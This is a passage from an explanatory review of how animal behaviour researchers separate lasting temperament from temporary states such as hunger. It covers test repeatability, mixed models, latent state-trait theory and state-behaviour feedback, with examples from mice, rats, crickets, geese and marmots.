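Andreatini and Bacellar (2000), in *Animal models*, tested each mouse twice, a week apart, in either the plus-maze or a test of how long it floats motionless in water. The intraclass correlations were between 0.02 and 0.05, so a mouse's first score barely predicted its second. The researchers conclude that these measures probably reflect state more than trait.

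Teixeira-Silva, Antunes and colleagues (2009), in *The free-exploratory paradigm as a model of trait anxiety in rats*, measured the share of time that male rats spent in the unfamiliar compartment. The intraclass correlation between tests was 0.805 for rats retested after one week and 0.760 for other rats retested after four weeks. A state that lasts only hours or days would not easily explain such a high correlation after four weeks.

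Teixeira-Silva and colleagues also calculated kappa, which measures how often two tests put an animal in the same category, after allowing for chance. It was 0.716 after one week but only 0.255 after four. The continuous scores still agreed well after a month, but a label such as "anxious" based on them would have been much less dependable.

One study used mice and the other rats, and their apparatus and measures also differed, so the gap between 0.05 and 0.8 does not show how much voluntary entry matters. In *Inter-individual differences in laboratory rats as revealed by three behavioural tasks*, Rudolfová, Petrásek and colleagues (2022) tested 36 male rats in the plus-maze three times over about three weeks. Time on the open arms had a repeatability of 0.26, or 0.36 after they allowed for the average change between tests. The plus-maze can therefore pick up some lasting differences, at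 least in rats.

A repeatability near zero means that little of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between animals. The rest could be passing anxiety or measurement error, so low repeatability doesn't show that a test measures state anxiety. Andreatini and Bacellar's result is good evidence against using a single plus-maze score to measure a mouse's temperament, but weaker evidence about what the score does measure.

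A fairer comparison would use the same apparatus and change only how the animal enters it. *Free versus forced exposure to an elevated plus-maze* did this with rats, forcing some into the maze, as is usual, and letting others explore it freely. The results suggested that some of the forced rats' entries into the open arms were attempts to escape the situation, so a frightened rat could get the same score as a bold one. Behaviour also seemed to depend less on previous experience of the maze when entry was free. These results support the reasoning behind free exploration, but the experiment did not establish whether free entry makes individual scores more repeatable.

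Free exploration does not remove the effects of hunger or time of day, and laboratories run it differently. Clément and colleagues' mice had a day to settle in, while those in the adolescence study lived alone for three days beforehand. In *Lockbox enrichment facilitates manipulative and cognitive activities for mice*, the researchers used a tunnel to carry each mouse to a starting cage and opened the doors a minute later, repeating this on three consecutive days. A mouse that arrived a minute ago may still be reacting to the move, so it may not be calm even if it chooses to enter the arena.

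Human evidence also suggests that the plus-maze is a poor test of trait anxiety. Gencturk and Unal describe a mixed-reality version for people. Participants who feared heights tended to avoid the open arms, and thrill-seekers tended to approach them, but measures of trait anxiety did not predict behaviour in the maze.

Selective breeding is another way to study trait anxiety. McNaughton and Lages (2024), in *Non-human contributions to personality neuroscience*, describe the Carioca rats, which researchers bred for either strong or weak freezing in a place associated with threat. Offspring do not inherit a parent's temporary state on the day of its test, so that state cannot explain a difference between the bred lines. The high-freezing rats also looked anxious in the plus-maze, but the low-freezing rats did not seem unusually calm and may instead differ in their dopamine system. Breeding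 for one measure can therefore change something other than the intended trait. Breeding also produces lines that differ on average, and does not identify which individuals in an ordinary colony are anxious.

### Averaging over several states

Varga and colleagues assume that behaviour in any of the common tests reflects the animal's state at the time, so a researcher can estimate the trait by measuring the state many times and averaging the results. They reject the idea that one apparatus measures state and another measures trait.

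Their three rounds of tests produced measures in different units, so they rescaled each one:

scaled score = −(animal's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose the rats' times on the open arms range from 10 to 50 seconds. A rat that spent 30 seconds there scores −(30 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10), or −0.5. The shortest time scores 0 and the longest scores −1, so a higher score means more anxiety. The single measure used only the first session of one test. The summary measure averaged an animal's scaled scores over repeated sessions of the same test, using time in the exposed area and number of entries for rats, but only entries for mice. The composite measure averaged scores across the three kinds of test.

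In the invented population, averaging four tests per animal leaves the trait variance at 4 and cuts the error variance from 3 to 0.75. If each animal's state varies independently from test to test, the state variance also falls from 3 to 0.75, and the trait accounts for 4 ÷ 5.5, or 0.73, of the variance in the averages. If states differ between animals but each animal's state is the same at all four tests, the state variance stays at 3, and the trait's share is only 4 ÷ 7.75, or 0.52.

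| State of each animal over the four tests | Trait's share in one test | Trait's share in the mean of four | Apparent repeatability of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent each time | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Half of the state variance carries over | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Always the same for that animal | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The last column is the repeatability a researcher would find by comparing this mean with the mean of four more tests under the same conditions. The trait makes up the smallest share of the scores that look most repeatable. More tests in the same state would help little, because even an unlimited number could not raise the trait's share above 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. Two tests in independent states reach that value.

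*Animal models of anxiety* (2008) argues that an animal's anxiety varies over short periods, so tests on different days can look less similar than they are. It proposes joining several tests in one apparatus and running them together. If two tests in the invented population responded equally to trait and state, their scores would correlate at 0.4 on independent days and 0.7 in one session. The combined apparatus would be a good way to check whether the tests respond to the same things, but the higher correlation would come from the shared state and would not show that the scores measured the trait better.

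As expected from their method, Varga and colleagues found that summary measures from different tests correlated consistently in both rats and mice, while single measures did not. Averages also predicted later behaviour better, including behaviour in a different kind of test. In 28 rats, the researchers paired one place with a threat and then measured how much the rats froze in a safe place. Single measures predicted this freezing poorly, and composites predicted it noticeably better. No measure predicted how strongly the rats startled at a loud noise, so the averages did not predict every reaction to something unpleasant.

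The researchers also looked for genes whose activity in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps regulate anxiety, varied with the scores of 27 rats. They report about four times as many such genes for summary measures as for single ones. They found three times as many for the light-dark box and eight times as many for the plus-maze, but none for the open field with either kind of measure.

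The gene results are weaker evidence than the behavioural predictions. The composite of all three tests should be the best measure of a general trait, yet it was associated with only two genes. Varga and colleagues suggest that the tests may reflect different forms of anxiety, which would make it less clear that the averages measure a single trait. When they measured 45 of the genes by a second method, the two sets of results correlated significantly for only eight. They attribute most of the mismatches to differences too small for the second method to detect reliably.

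The choice of test still matters when researchers average scores across sessions. Two sessions of the light-dark box gave 96 per cent of the best prediction that Varga and colleagues achieved, and one session was about as informative as several in the plus-maze. These results also count against classing the light-dark box as a test of state anxiety. *Bridging human and animal personality* compared five tests. The open field had a repeatability of about zero, while a new test designed to trigger approach and avoidance separately reached 0.36, and 0.43 in a second group of animals.

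Varga and colleagues recommend three light-dark tests, one day apart. This is practical, but with such short gaps the scores would still reflect any state that lasts a week, and group housing could keep each animal in its own steady state throughout. The researchers did not deliberately vary hunger or recent stress between their ordinary sessions, so they relied on the animals' states changing on their own. A researcher worried about a particular state could do better by testing each animal at different levels of it.

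### Does repeated testing change the animal?

The main objection to averaging scores from repeated tests is that a test is new to an animal only the first time. After one session in the plus-maze, rodents tend to explore the open arms less, and benzodiazepines, a class of anxiety drugs, affect their behaviour less. Researchers call this problem one-trial tolerance, and many laboratories therefore use each animal only once.

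Repeated testing can raise or lower exploration. In Varga and colleagues' rats and mice, time on the open arms fell over repeated sessions. It rose in the eight rats that Schrader and colleagues tested 13 times, twice a week for 15 minutes. The overall trend went from about 93 seconds in the first session to about 243 in the last. These rats were on a mildly restricted diet meant to encourage exploration, which may have contributed to the rise. Their total movement showed no clear trend, so researchers can probably repeat a measure of general activity more safely than a measure of avoidance.

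Researchers can subtract a change that is the same for every animal, but a change in what the test measures is more serious. Rudolfová and colleagues looked for groups of scores that rose and fell together across their rats. Time on the open arms in the first two sessions belonged strongly to one group, with loadings of −0.98 and −0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the third session the loading was only −0.07. With 36 rats this pattern is uncertain, but it suggests that the third session measured something different from the first two. If so, averaging all three would combine different measures.

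Varga and colleagues accept that repetition changes behaviour in the plus-maze, but argue that this does not explain the advantage of averaging. Time in the lit half of the light-dark box did not change significantly over the three sessions, although how often rats entered it did. The best averages predicted better than most single scores, whichever session those came from. If averages predicted well only because experienced animals behave more predictably, a single score from a late session should have predicted about as well. Correlations between different tests grew steadily as the researchers combined more measurements, but did not depend on which session the single scores came from.

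This evidence makes it unlikely that experience alone produced the result. However, animals may differ in how they adapt to repeated testing, and the averages may partly measure this difference. The prediction of freezing is more convincing on this point than the prediction of behaviour under brighter light, because the rats had no earlier experience of the freezing test to carry over.

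## Separating the individual from its state with statistics

Even with a careful design, some animals will be hungrier than others when they are tested. If researchers test each animal several times and record its condition each time, they can estimate how much that condition changed the scores. They usually do this with a mixed model, a form of regression for repeated measurements of the same individuals.

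### Building a mixed model

The simplest version has three parts:

score = population mean + individual's deviation + residual

The individual's deviation is the same in all of its tests. The residual is whatever remains, and it changes from test to test. It includes measurement error and the effects of any unrecorded state.

Researchers usually assume that the deviations of all the animals follow a bell curve around zero, and they estimate how wide that curve is. This gives the among-individual variance. The variance of the residuals is the within-individual variance, and the two together give the repeatability. The estimate for any one animal then depends partly on the others:

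estimated deviation = (animal's average − population mean) × among-individual variance ÷ (among-individual variance + within-individual variance ÷ number of tests)

Suppose the variance is 4 between mice and 6 within a mouse from test to test. A mouse that scores 5 points above the mean in its only test has an estimated deviation of 2 points. If it averages 5 points above the mean over three tests, the estimate rises to 3.3.

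To allow for hunger, researchers add it as a predictor:

score = population mean + slope × hunger + individual's deviation + residual

The slope is the number of points each extra hour without food adds, and here it is the same for every animal. A mixed model contains both shared terms like this one, called fixed effects, and terms that vary among individuals, called random effects.

Suppose that a typical mouse scores 10 just after a meal and gains half a point for each hour without food. Two mice take two tests each:

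| Mouse | Hours without food | Score | Typical score at that hunger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 13 | 11 | +2 |
| A | 10 | 17 | 15 | +2 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 17 | 17 | 0 |

Mouse B has a higher average score than mouse A, 16 to 15, but only because mouse B was hungrier when tested. At the same level of hunger, mouse A scores 2 points higher.

### Usual hunger and today's hunger

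A single slope for hunger combines the comparison between a mouse's hungrier and less hungry days with the comparison between mice that are usually hungry and mice that are usually full. These two comparisons can give slopes with opposite signs. Suppose each extra hour without food raises a mouse's score by 1 point, but bold mice win more of the food in the cage, so mice that usually go an hour longer without food score 1 point lower on average. A model with one slope could then show no effect of hunger.

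Within-individual centring separates the two. Researchers average an animal's hunger over all its tests and subtract that average from its hunger at each one. A mouse tested after 3, 6 and 9 hours without food has a usual hunger of 6 hours and departures of −3, 0 and +3. The model then has a slope for each part:

score = population mean + within slope × (today's hunger − usual hunger) + between slope × usual hunger + individual's deviation + residual

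*Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* presents this model alongside the single-slope version, in reply to critics of centring. *Spatio-temporal variation in territory quality and oxidative status*, a study of Seychelles warblers, shows how to check whether the split is necessary. The researchers first split territory quality into each bird's average and the departures from that average. They then fitted a second model with the original measurement and the bird's average. In that model, the coefficient of the average equals the between-bird slope minus the within-bird slope, so if it is near zero, one slope may be enough.

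The within-animal slope better estimates how a temporary state affects a score, because it compares each animal with itself. The between-animal slope is harder to interpret, because hunger may have changed the animals' behaviour, or their behaviour may have determined how much they ate.

*State dependence explains individual variation in nest defence behaviour* (De Jong, Nicolaus and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to barnacle geese on Spitsbergen. Over 15 breeding seasons, observers walked slowly towards nests and counted how many paces away they were when the female fled. They recorded 4,353 approaches to 465 females, and treated females that fled at shorter distances as bolder.

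On average, the geese let people come closer later in the season and at older ages. This could have happened without any goose changing its behaviour, if shy females lost their nests or died earlier. But when the researchers separated changes within females from differences between them, they found that individual females had become bolder.

The geese may also have become used to people, since a female tested late in the season or in old age had usually been visited more often. De Jong and colleagues compared models with and without the number of earlier visits. Centring does not solve this problem, because habituation also happens within individuals.

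### When animals respond by different amounts

De Jong and colleagues also found that bolder geese changed more than shy ones. To describe such differences, researchers give each animal its own line, called a behavioural reaction norm, which shows how its behaviour changes across conditions:

score = population mean + individual's deviation + (average slope + individual's slope deviation) × hunger + residual

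Two mice in an earlier example scored 10 and 9 when fed, and 12 and 15 when hungry. If hunger is 0 for a fed mouse and 1 for a hungry one, their lines are 10 + 2 × hunger and 9 + 6 × hunger. The lines cross at a hunger of 0.25, so the first mouse scores higher below that level and the second scores higher above it. A model with a shared slope misses the reversal:

| Mouse | Actual score, fed | Actual score, hungry | Shared-slope model, fed | Shared-slope model, hungry |
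|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| Second | 9 | 15 | 10 | 14 |

In the shared-slope model, the second mouse is 1 point bolder in both states. The model treats the rest of the difference as residual variation, although it comes from how each mouse responds to hunger.

Individual slopes also make the among-individual variance depend on the state:

among-individual variance = variance when fed + 2 × hunger × covariance + hunger² × variance of slopes

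The covariance between fed scores and slopes is positive if animals that score high when fed also respond more to hunger, and negative if they respond less. Suppose the among-individual variance is 4 in fed animals, the variance of slopes is also 4 and the residual variance is 3. Repeatability among fed animals is then 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. If the slopes are unrelated to the fed scores, the among-individual variance in hungry animals is 8 and repeatability rises to 0.73. With a covariance of −3, the variance in hungry animals is 2 and repeatability is 0.40.

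*A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data* (Hertel, Niemelä and colleagues, 2020) describes perch that swam more in warmer water. Some increased their activity more than others, so the differences between individuals grew with temperature. Hertel and colleagues also analysed the movements of 35 African elephants and found that some stayed closer to their own fitted line than others. The usual mixed model has one residual variance for all animals, so it makes an erratic animal's score look more dependable than it is.

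Leaving out individual slopes can also make the average effect of hunger look too certain. If a few mice react strongly and the researcher tests each of them ten times, the model may treat each mouse's ten tests as nearly independent evidence about mice in general, when they are closer to ten measurements of the same unusual reaction.

Mixed models can also separate state from trait in correlations between behaviours. If mice are more active and bolder when hungry, the two scores will rise and fall together even if active mice are not generally bolder. With repeated tests of both behaviours, researchers can estimate one correlation between the animals' averages and another between their daily departures from those averages. Only the first supports the idea that boldness and activity are linked as lasting traits.

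### Repeatability before and after adjustment

Once a model includes an animal's state, researchers can calculate two repeatabilities. Unadjusted repeatability includes variation caused by the state and measures how well one score predicts the same animal's next score under the study's ordinary conditions. Adjusted repeatability excludes that variation and measures how well one score would predict the next if every test took place in the same state.

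Adjustment can raise or lower repeatability. In the invented population with variances of 4, 3 and 3, adjusting for perfectly measured hunger raises repeatability from 0.40 to 0.57 if hunger varies at random, but lowers it from 0.70 to 0.57 if each mouse always has its own hunger level. A higher adjusted repeatability therefore does not mean that a single unadjusted score has become more dependable.

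The same choice arises with differences between observers. In *Environmental heterogeneity and population differences in blue tits personality traits*, observer identity accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in how close the birds came, but only 3 per cent of the variance in aggression during handling. Excluding that 27 per cent from the total variance multiplies any repeatability by 1 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.37. The adjusted value is reasonable for comparing birds measured by the same person, but it would be too high for scores collected by different people. The researchers reported both values.

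### Crickets moved between burrows

Adjustment works only if the state or location varies enough within individuals for the model to separate its effect from differences between individuals. Niemelä and Dingemanse (2017), in *Individual versus pseudo-repeatability in behaviour*, tested this in wild field crickets by repeatedly measuring flight initiation distance, the distance at which an animal flees an approaching threat. A cricket might flee early because it is cautious or because its burrow is exposed.

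The researchers moved some crickets from burrow to burrow and tested them at each one. They tested others at the different burrows the crickets chose, and kept a third group at a single burrow. For the two groups that changed burrows, the researchers could divide the variance into individual, burrow and residual components.

| Adult crickets | Individual's share | Burrow's share | Repeatability without separating the burrow |
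|---|---|---|---|
| Moved by the researchers | 17.8% | 8.7% | – |
| Moved naturally | 17.2% | 10.3% | – |
| Kept at one burrow | Inseparable from burrow | Inseparable from individual | 31.1% |

If a cricket always stays at one burrow, the effects of the cricket and the burrow repeat together at every test, so no model fitted to those data can separate their effects on how early the cricket flees. The individual and burrow shares add up to 26.5 per cent in the crickets the researchers moved and 27.5 per cent in those that moved naturally, so the burrow could explain most of the higher figure of 31.1 per cent. The remaining few percentage points may be due to chance or to the confinement.

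Carrying a cricket to a new burrow could have biased the results, because crickets may differ in how they respond to handling. Lasting differences would have increased the individual's share in the moved crickets, while unpredictable reactions would have increased the residual. The shares were similar in crickets that moved by themselves, and the researchers detected no effect of moving the animals on the average distance or its variance.

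In juveniles moved between burrows, the individual explained 10.0 per cent of the variance and the burrow 6.0 per cent. Juveniles do not change burrows naturally, so the researchers had to move them to separate the two effects, and could not check these shares against an undisturbed group. They recommend such experiments especially for animals that rarely move.

Like a burrow, a cage, a feeding order or a regular testing hour can make differences in conditions look like differences between individuals. If mouse A always lives in one cage and mouse B in another, adding cage to the model will not separate the effect of the mouse from the effect of the cage. The researcher has to swap the mice between cages, or at least test several mice from each cage.

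The 2009 meta-analysis that gave the average repeatability of 0.37 found that behaviour was more repeatable in the field than in the laboratory. The researchers had expected the opposite because conditions outdoors change. Lasting differences between places could similarly have raised the field values, since wild animals often stay in their own territories. The field and laboratory studies also differed in the species and behaviours they measured, which could also explain the result.

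### Why tests close together look more consistent

Any state that lasts from one test to the next, like the ten-day infection in an earlier example, increases repeatability. Measurements taken close together resemble each other more than measurements taken further apart, a pattern statisticians call temporal autocorrelation.

Suppose that, in the same invented population, the correlation between a mouse's state on one day and the next is 0.8, and that it falls by the same proportion with each further day. The expected correlation between two tests is then

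(4 + 3 × 0.8^days between tests) ÷ 10

This gives 0.64 for tests a day apart, 0.46 after a week and 0.40 after four weeks. The trait variance is 4 throughout, so mice tested on consecutive days look more consistent only because much of their state on the first day persists into the second.

Mitchell, Dujon and colleagues (2019) showed in *Temporal autocorrelation*, using real data and simulations, that ignoring the correlation between successive residuals inflates estimates of repeatability and of how much individuals differ in their change over time. An animal that is hungry throughout a short series of tests will have a wrong estimated average, and one that gradually recovers from an illness can seem to have a lasting trend of its own. Mitchell and colleagues provide code for models in which each residual depends partly on the one before. These models suit data from tracking devices, which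 record an animal many times, but two or three temperament tests provide too little information to estimate the correlation well.

The 2009 meta-analysis also compared 690 repeatability estimates from tests less than a year apart with 69 from longer intervals. With all studies included, there was no clear difference (p = 0.35). However, two unusually large studies, one of habitat choice in kestrels and one of courtship in fruit flies, strongly influenced the averages. Without them, repeatability was higher over the shorter intervals (p < 0.001). This is only indirect evidence about gaps of days or weeks, and the short- and long-interval studies measured different animals.

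*Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes and implications for fisheries management* compared repeatability within and between months. The repeatability of distance travelled in the open field was 0.80 between tests in January and 0.56 between tests in March. Between January and March, it was 0.48 for the first trials and 0.36 for the second. The uncertainty interval for March overlapped widely with those of both long-term estimates, but the interval for January hardly overlapped with them. The lower long-term repeatability may not come from temporary states alone, because young fish may also change as they grow.

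Meijdam and colleagues found the same pattern in great tits. The time at which each bird became active was considerably more consistent over short periods than over long ones. The researchers suggest that weather, food supply and the birds' internal state change slowly, so measurements taken close together are made under similar conditions.

Some researchers calculate short-term and long-term repeatability from one model. De Jong and colleagues included one random effect for each goose and another for each goose in each year. Long-term repeatability is the share of the variation in scores due to the first effect, while short-term repeatability is the share due to both. The difference is the part of the consistency within a season that does not last into other seasons.

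### A few degrees of warming

A statistical model cannot adjust for a state that nobody recorded, so even small changes in water temperature are worth recording. *Small within-day increases in temperature affects boldness and alters personality* (Biro, Beckmann and Stamps, 2010) reports large effects in the young of two coral reef fish species. The water normally varied by less than 3°C during the day, but within this range the fish were on average more active, bold and aggressive in warmer water. The effect appeared with both natural and experimental changes in temperature.

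If a researcher always tests one fish in the cool morning and another in the warmer afternoon, temperature will make the second look consistently bolder. Recording the temperature at each test would let the researcher include it in the model.

The effect does not occur in every fish study. In *Effect of Warming on Personality of Mosquitofish (Gambusia affinis) and Medaka Fish*, temperature had no significant effect on how long either species stayed outside a shelter. Mosquitofish averaged 186 seconds in warm water and 169 in the control group, while medaka averaged 197 and 200, respectively. But the warm-water mosquitofish were more sociable and exploratory. The fish had been acclimated to their temperatures, so the experiment does not show how they would respond to a change within one day.

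Recording the temperature may not be enough to correct for it, because its effect can change. Joynson, Beckmann and Biro, in *Behavioural plasticity adjusts rapidly to repeated temperature increases*, warmed woodlice by 5°C for two days a week. The first warming made them much bolder, but the difference between warm and cool days shrank over the next two weeks, mainly because the woodlice also became much bolder at the cooler temperature. A correction based on the first week would have been too large by the third, so the model would need a temperature effect that changes with experience.

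### Trait, occasion and error

In an ordinary mixed model with one score per test, unrecorded states and measurement error both end up in the residual. Latent state-trait theory, from human psychology, separates them. Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, describe the revised version of the theory, which divides a score into three parts:

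score = trait + occasion + error

The occasion term is the person's departure from their trait level at that time. It includes the effects of the situation and the person's own reaction to it. "Latent" means that researchers infer the trait and the occasion effect from patterns in the scores, because they cannot observe them directly. The theory then defines three shares of variance:

consistency = trait variance ÷ total variance

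occasion specificity = occasion variance ÷ total variance

reliability = consistency + occasion specificity

To separate the effect of the occasion from error, researchers need at least two measurements on each occasion, such as two halves of a test. Suppose that each half has a trait variance of 4, an occasion variance of 3 and an error variance of 3. Two halves from the same day share the trait and the occasion, so their covariance is 7. Halves from different days share only the trait, so their covariance is 4. The difference between these covariances is the occasion variance of 3. Subtracting the same-day covariance from the total variance of 10 gives the error variance, also 3. Dividing by the total variance gives a consistency of 0.4 for the trait, an occasion specificity of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.7 for the two combined.

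Consistency and occasion specificity would help show what a test with low repeatability measures. If consistency is low but occasion specificity is high, the test measures a passing state well. If both are low, it mostly measures noise. The low plus-maze repeatability that Andreatini and Bacellar found could fit either case.

Nacke and Mayer also define within-person reliability as occasion variance divided by the sum of occasion and error variance. In the example it is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. A good trait measure can also be a good measure of change. An accurate intelligence test, for example, could have high within-person reliability even though people's results barely change from day to day, because it would still measure the small changes well.

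Researchers have applied latent state-trait models to animals, but to study cognition rather than temperament. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023), Bohn, Eckert and colleagues tested 43 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans at Leipzig Zoo. They repeated a set of tasks about every two weeks for 28 rounds. The tasks included following a person's gaze and using the sound of a shaken cup to work out which of two cups held food. The researchers split each task's trials in half to separate occasion effects from error.

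Across tasks, the trait explained more than 75 per cent of the reliable variance, which is the variance left after removing error. The rest came from the occasion, such as changes in attention or motivation. At a reliability of 0.75, a trait share of 75 per cent would be about 56 per cent of the raw-score variance.

When the apes had to choose the larger of two amounts of food, their scores correlated less well from one round to the next than in the other tasks. According to the model, this was mainly due to measurement error, with a reliability of only 0.47, rather than changes in the apes' ability. Once error was separated out, the differences between apes were highly stable.

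The model with one fixed trait also no longer fitted well when the trait itself changed. Partway through the second half of the study, a few apes suddenly improved at finding food by ruling out an empty cup, and they stayed better. Bohn and colleagues therefore estimated separate traits for the earlier and later rounds.

Temperament researchers more often infer state and trait from repeatability. *Repeatability of an attention bias test for sheep* reports three trials of a test in which sheep could eat or watch the place where a dog had appeared. Vigilance was moderately repeatable, and attention to the dog's location was the least repeatable measure. That attention may depend more on the sheep's state, but it may also be measured with more noise. A latent state-trait analysis with two measurements per trial could help separate these explanations.

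For a rodent test, a researcher could compare alternate minutes of one session, or use two tests in the combined apparatus proposed in *Animal models of anxiety*. Comparing the first and second halves of a session would work less well, because a mouse may settle over time. But the theory does not remove pseudo-repeatability. If a mouse is equally hungry on every occasion, the effect of its hunger counts as part of its trait.

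### How much data the models need

More detailed models need more tests. In the 2009 meta-analysis, most studies had measured their animals only twice. For a true repeatability of 0.4, a standard approximation gives the following 95 per cent intervals:

| Number of animals | Tests per animal | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 0.09 to 0.71 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
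| 100 | 4 | 0.29 to 0.51 |

With 30 animals and two tests each, a researcher could not reliably distinguish a repeatability of 0.4 from one of 0.57, so comparing adjusted and unadjusted values would often be inconclusive. One of the long-term estimates in the cod study had an interval of 0.02 to 0.62.

Splitting a sample makes repeatability estimates less certain. In *Habitat Isolation Effects on Personality in a Ground Beetle, Carabus convexus*, all the measures were significantly repeatable when the researchers analysed both sexes together, but only the number of squares visited was significantly repeatable in males alone. This does not show that males are less consistent, because the smaller sample could also explain the difference.

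Individual slopes are even harder to estimate, because each animal must be tested several times across the range of states. De Jong and colleagues describe the methods for separating changes within individuals from differences between them as "notoriously data hungry". They had thousands of observations of long-lived geese, far more than most laboratories collect.

Small samples are less of a problem for simple latent state-trait calculations. *Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* used the covariance method from the earlier example because its sample was too small for a full model. It cites evidence that the method gives nearly unbiased estimates with as few as ten people. But an unbiased estimate is correct only on average, so the estimate from a single study of ten animals could still be far from the true value.

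Adjusting for a poorly measured state can still leave a trait's repeatability overestimated, and testing more animals makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Hours since the last meal, for instance, are only a rough measure of hunger. Suppose that hunger differs between mice in the invented population but stays constant for each mouse, and that the recorded hours capture half of the resulting variance of 3. Adjustment removes 1.5, but the other 1.5 remains as consistent differences between mice. The adjusted repeatability is therefore (4 + 1.5) ÷ 8.5, or 0.65, although the trait accounts for only 4 ÷ 8.5, or 0.47, of the remaining variance.

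## When a state is part of the temperament

Many behavioural ecologists think a lasting condition can be the reason an animal is bold or shy, so a researcher who removes the condition's effect from a temperament score also removes part of the temperament. For example, a mouse that misses a meal is hungry for a few hours, but a mouse that always eats last may be hungry for most of its life. Adjusting for hunger treats both mice alike, even though hunger may be part of the reason the second mouse is bold or shy.

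*Animal personality and state–behaviour feedbacks* (Sih, Mathot and colleagues, 2014) defines "state" broadly, as any feature of an animal that changes what it gains or loses by its actions. This covers energy reserves and hormone levels, which can change within hours, but also body size, metabolic rate and social rank, which can stay stable for months or years.

Suppose bold fish eat more, so a fish 2 points bolder than another usually weighs 10 grams more. A model that adjusts for weight will subtract 2 points from the heavier fish's score, making the two fish appear equally bold. But the heavier fish does take more risks, and it will probably still do so next month.

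### How behaviour can keep a state in place

Body size changes slowly, so it could easily make an animal's behaviour consistent. Energy reserves can change within days, but Sih and colleagues explain how animals could still differ in them for a long time. If a well-fed animal escapes predators more easily, it can risk feeding in the open, where it finds more food and stays well fed, while a thin animal has to hide and so stays thin. This is positive feedback, in which a behaviour reinforces the state that led to it. In negative feedback, the behaviour reverses the state. A thin animal takes risks to find food, fills up and becomes cautious again, and the difference between it and its neighbours disappears.

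Sih and colleagues describe the loop with two equations, which in simplified form are:

state now = previous state + a × previous behaviour + chance

behaviour now = b × state now + chance

Here a is the effect of behaviour on state, and b is the effect of state on behaviour. Leaving chance aside, the difference between two animals' states is multiplied by 1 + a × b at each step. Suppose two fish differ by 10 grams. If a × b is 0.1, the difference grows to 26 grams after ten steps, and if it is −0.1, the difference shrinks to 3.5 grams. In the equations, a growing difference never stops growing, but real animals have limits on how heavy or bold they can get.

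Feedback is also positive when a and b are both negative. An animal with good prospects of breeding later may be cautious, which preserves those prospects, while an animal with poor prospects takes risks that make them worse. So asset protection can maintain differences between animals, but it erodes them if taking risks brings in food that improves an animal's prospects.

Which kind of feedback is stronger depends on the surroundings. In a 2010 model by Luttbeg and Sih, lasting differences are most likely where conditions are neither very good nor very bad. When food is plentiful and predators are few, even thin animals can feed safely and catch up. Even strong animals gain little from being bold when food is scarce and predators are many. In between, strong animals can benefit from risks that would kill weak ones, so a small early advantage can last.

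Salamander larvae show how a predator could break such a loop. Larvae with wide mouths can eat other larvae, and this food makes them grow and widens their mouths further. But when predators are around, the cannibals move less and meet fewer victims, so their size advantage stops reinforcing itself.

Social rank can also maintain itself. Subordinate animals may feed in poor places to avoid the dominant ones, and then lack the resources to rise in rank. Hunger may likewise help keep laboratory mice low-ranking if their cage-mates always eat first.

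Feedback between state and behaviour should be detectable in repeated measurements. If the feedback is positive, animals that start out bolder than average should move further from the average over time, so that their fitted lines fan out. If it is negative, the lines should converge. Researchers can also change the state, for example by fattening the animals, and then track their behaviour. The fattened animals should go on behaving differently if the feedback is positive and return to their earlier behaviour if it is negative.

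Sih and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to adjust scores for body size or energy reserves, and not to give every animal the same social surroundings. This makes sense in a study of why animals differ, because the adjustment could remove the pattern the researcher is looking for. But it goes too far as a general rule, because without any correction, a mouse that happened to be hungry on its test days would count as bold, even if no feedback kept it hungry.

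### Does feedback explain much in real animals?

Lasting states seem to have a small effect on behaviour in the animals studied so far. A 2018 meta-analysis estimated how much of the variation in behaviour between individuals is associated with variation in their metabolism, hormones, weight or size. Only 22 per cent of the studies that claimed to report such a link had actually estimated it, which requires separating lasting differences between animals from changes within each animal.

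More aggressive, bold, exploratory or active animals tended to be larger and heavier, with higher metabolic rates and hormone levels. But state and behaviour shared only about 5 per cent of the variation among individuals, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. Removing 5 per cent of the trait variance in the invented population would lower repeatability only from 0.40 to 0.39.

The meta-analysis gives four possible explanations for this result. Internal states may explain little of why individuals differ. Several states may act together, or their effects may be nonlinear. The important causes may have nothing to do with internal states. The studies may also have tested the theory badly.

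More than one of these readings could be true. Dingemanse and Wolf (2010), in *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, had already reviewed models in which lasting differences evolve without any difference in state, which would fit the third reading. The fourth is also plausible, given how few studies had estimated the right quantity. But poor tests would weaken the evidence for the theory as much as the evidence against it.

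In *Mixed support for state maintaining risky personality traits in yellow-bellied marmots*, Petelle, Martin and Blumstein (2019) looked for the fanning pattern in wild Colorado marmots, which are large burrowing rodents. From 2002 to 2012, they recorded how 1,201 marmots reacted to 8,990 captures. Marmots scored higher for defensive aggression if they struggled, bit the cage, chattered their teeth, called in alarm or hesitated to enter the handling bag. The researchers also measured activity and exploration in nearly 180 marmots in a square arena that was bare for three minutes and had a mirror for another three.

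As the marmots aged and put on weight, those that showed more defensive aggression to begin with became increasingly aggressive relative to the others. Differences in activity and exploration, however, shrank as the marmots gained weight. Heavier marmots were also less aggressive and less active on average, although the theory of state-dependent safety predicts that animals in good condition take more risks. Petelle and colleagues suggest that marmots can now grow without much danger, because earlier snowmelt gives them a longer feeding season and they can eat close to their burrows.

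Even the result for defensive aggression only partly supports feedback. The researchers did not show that struggling in a trap, or whatever that behaviour reflects in daily life, makes a marmot heavier, so the growing differences could have another cause. For activity and exploration, the marmots averaged only about two arena trials each, which is very little for estimating how each animal's behaviour changes with its weight.

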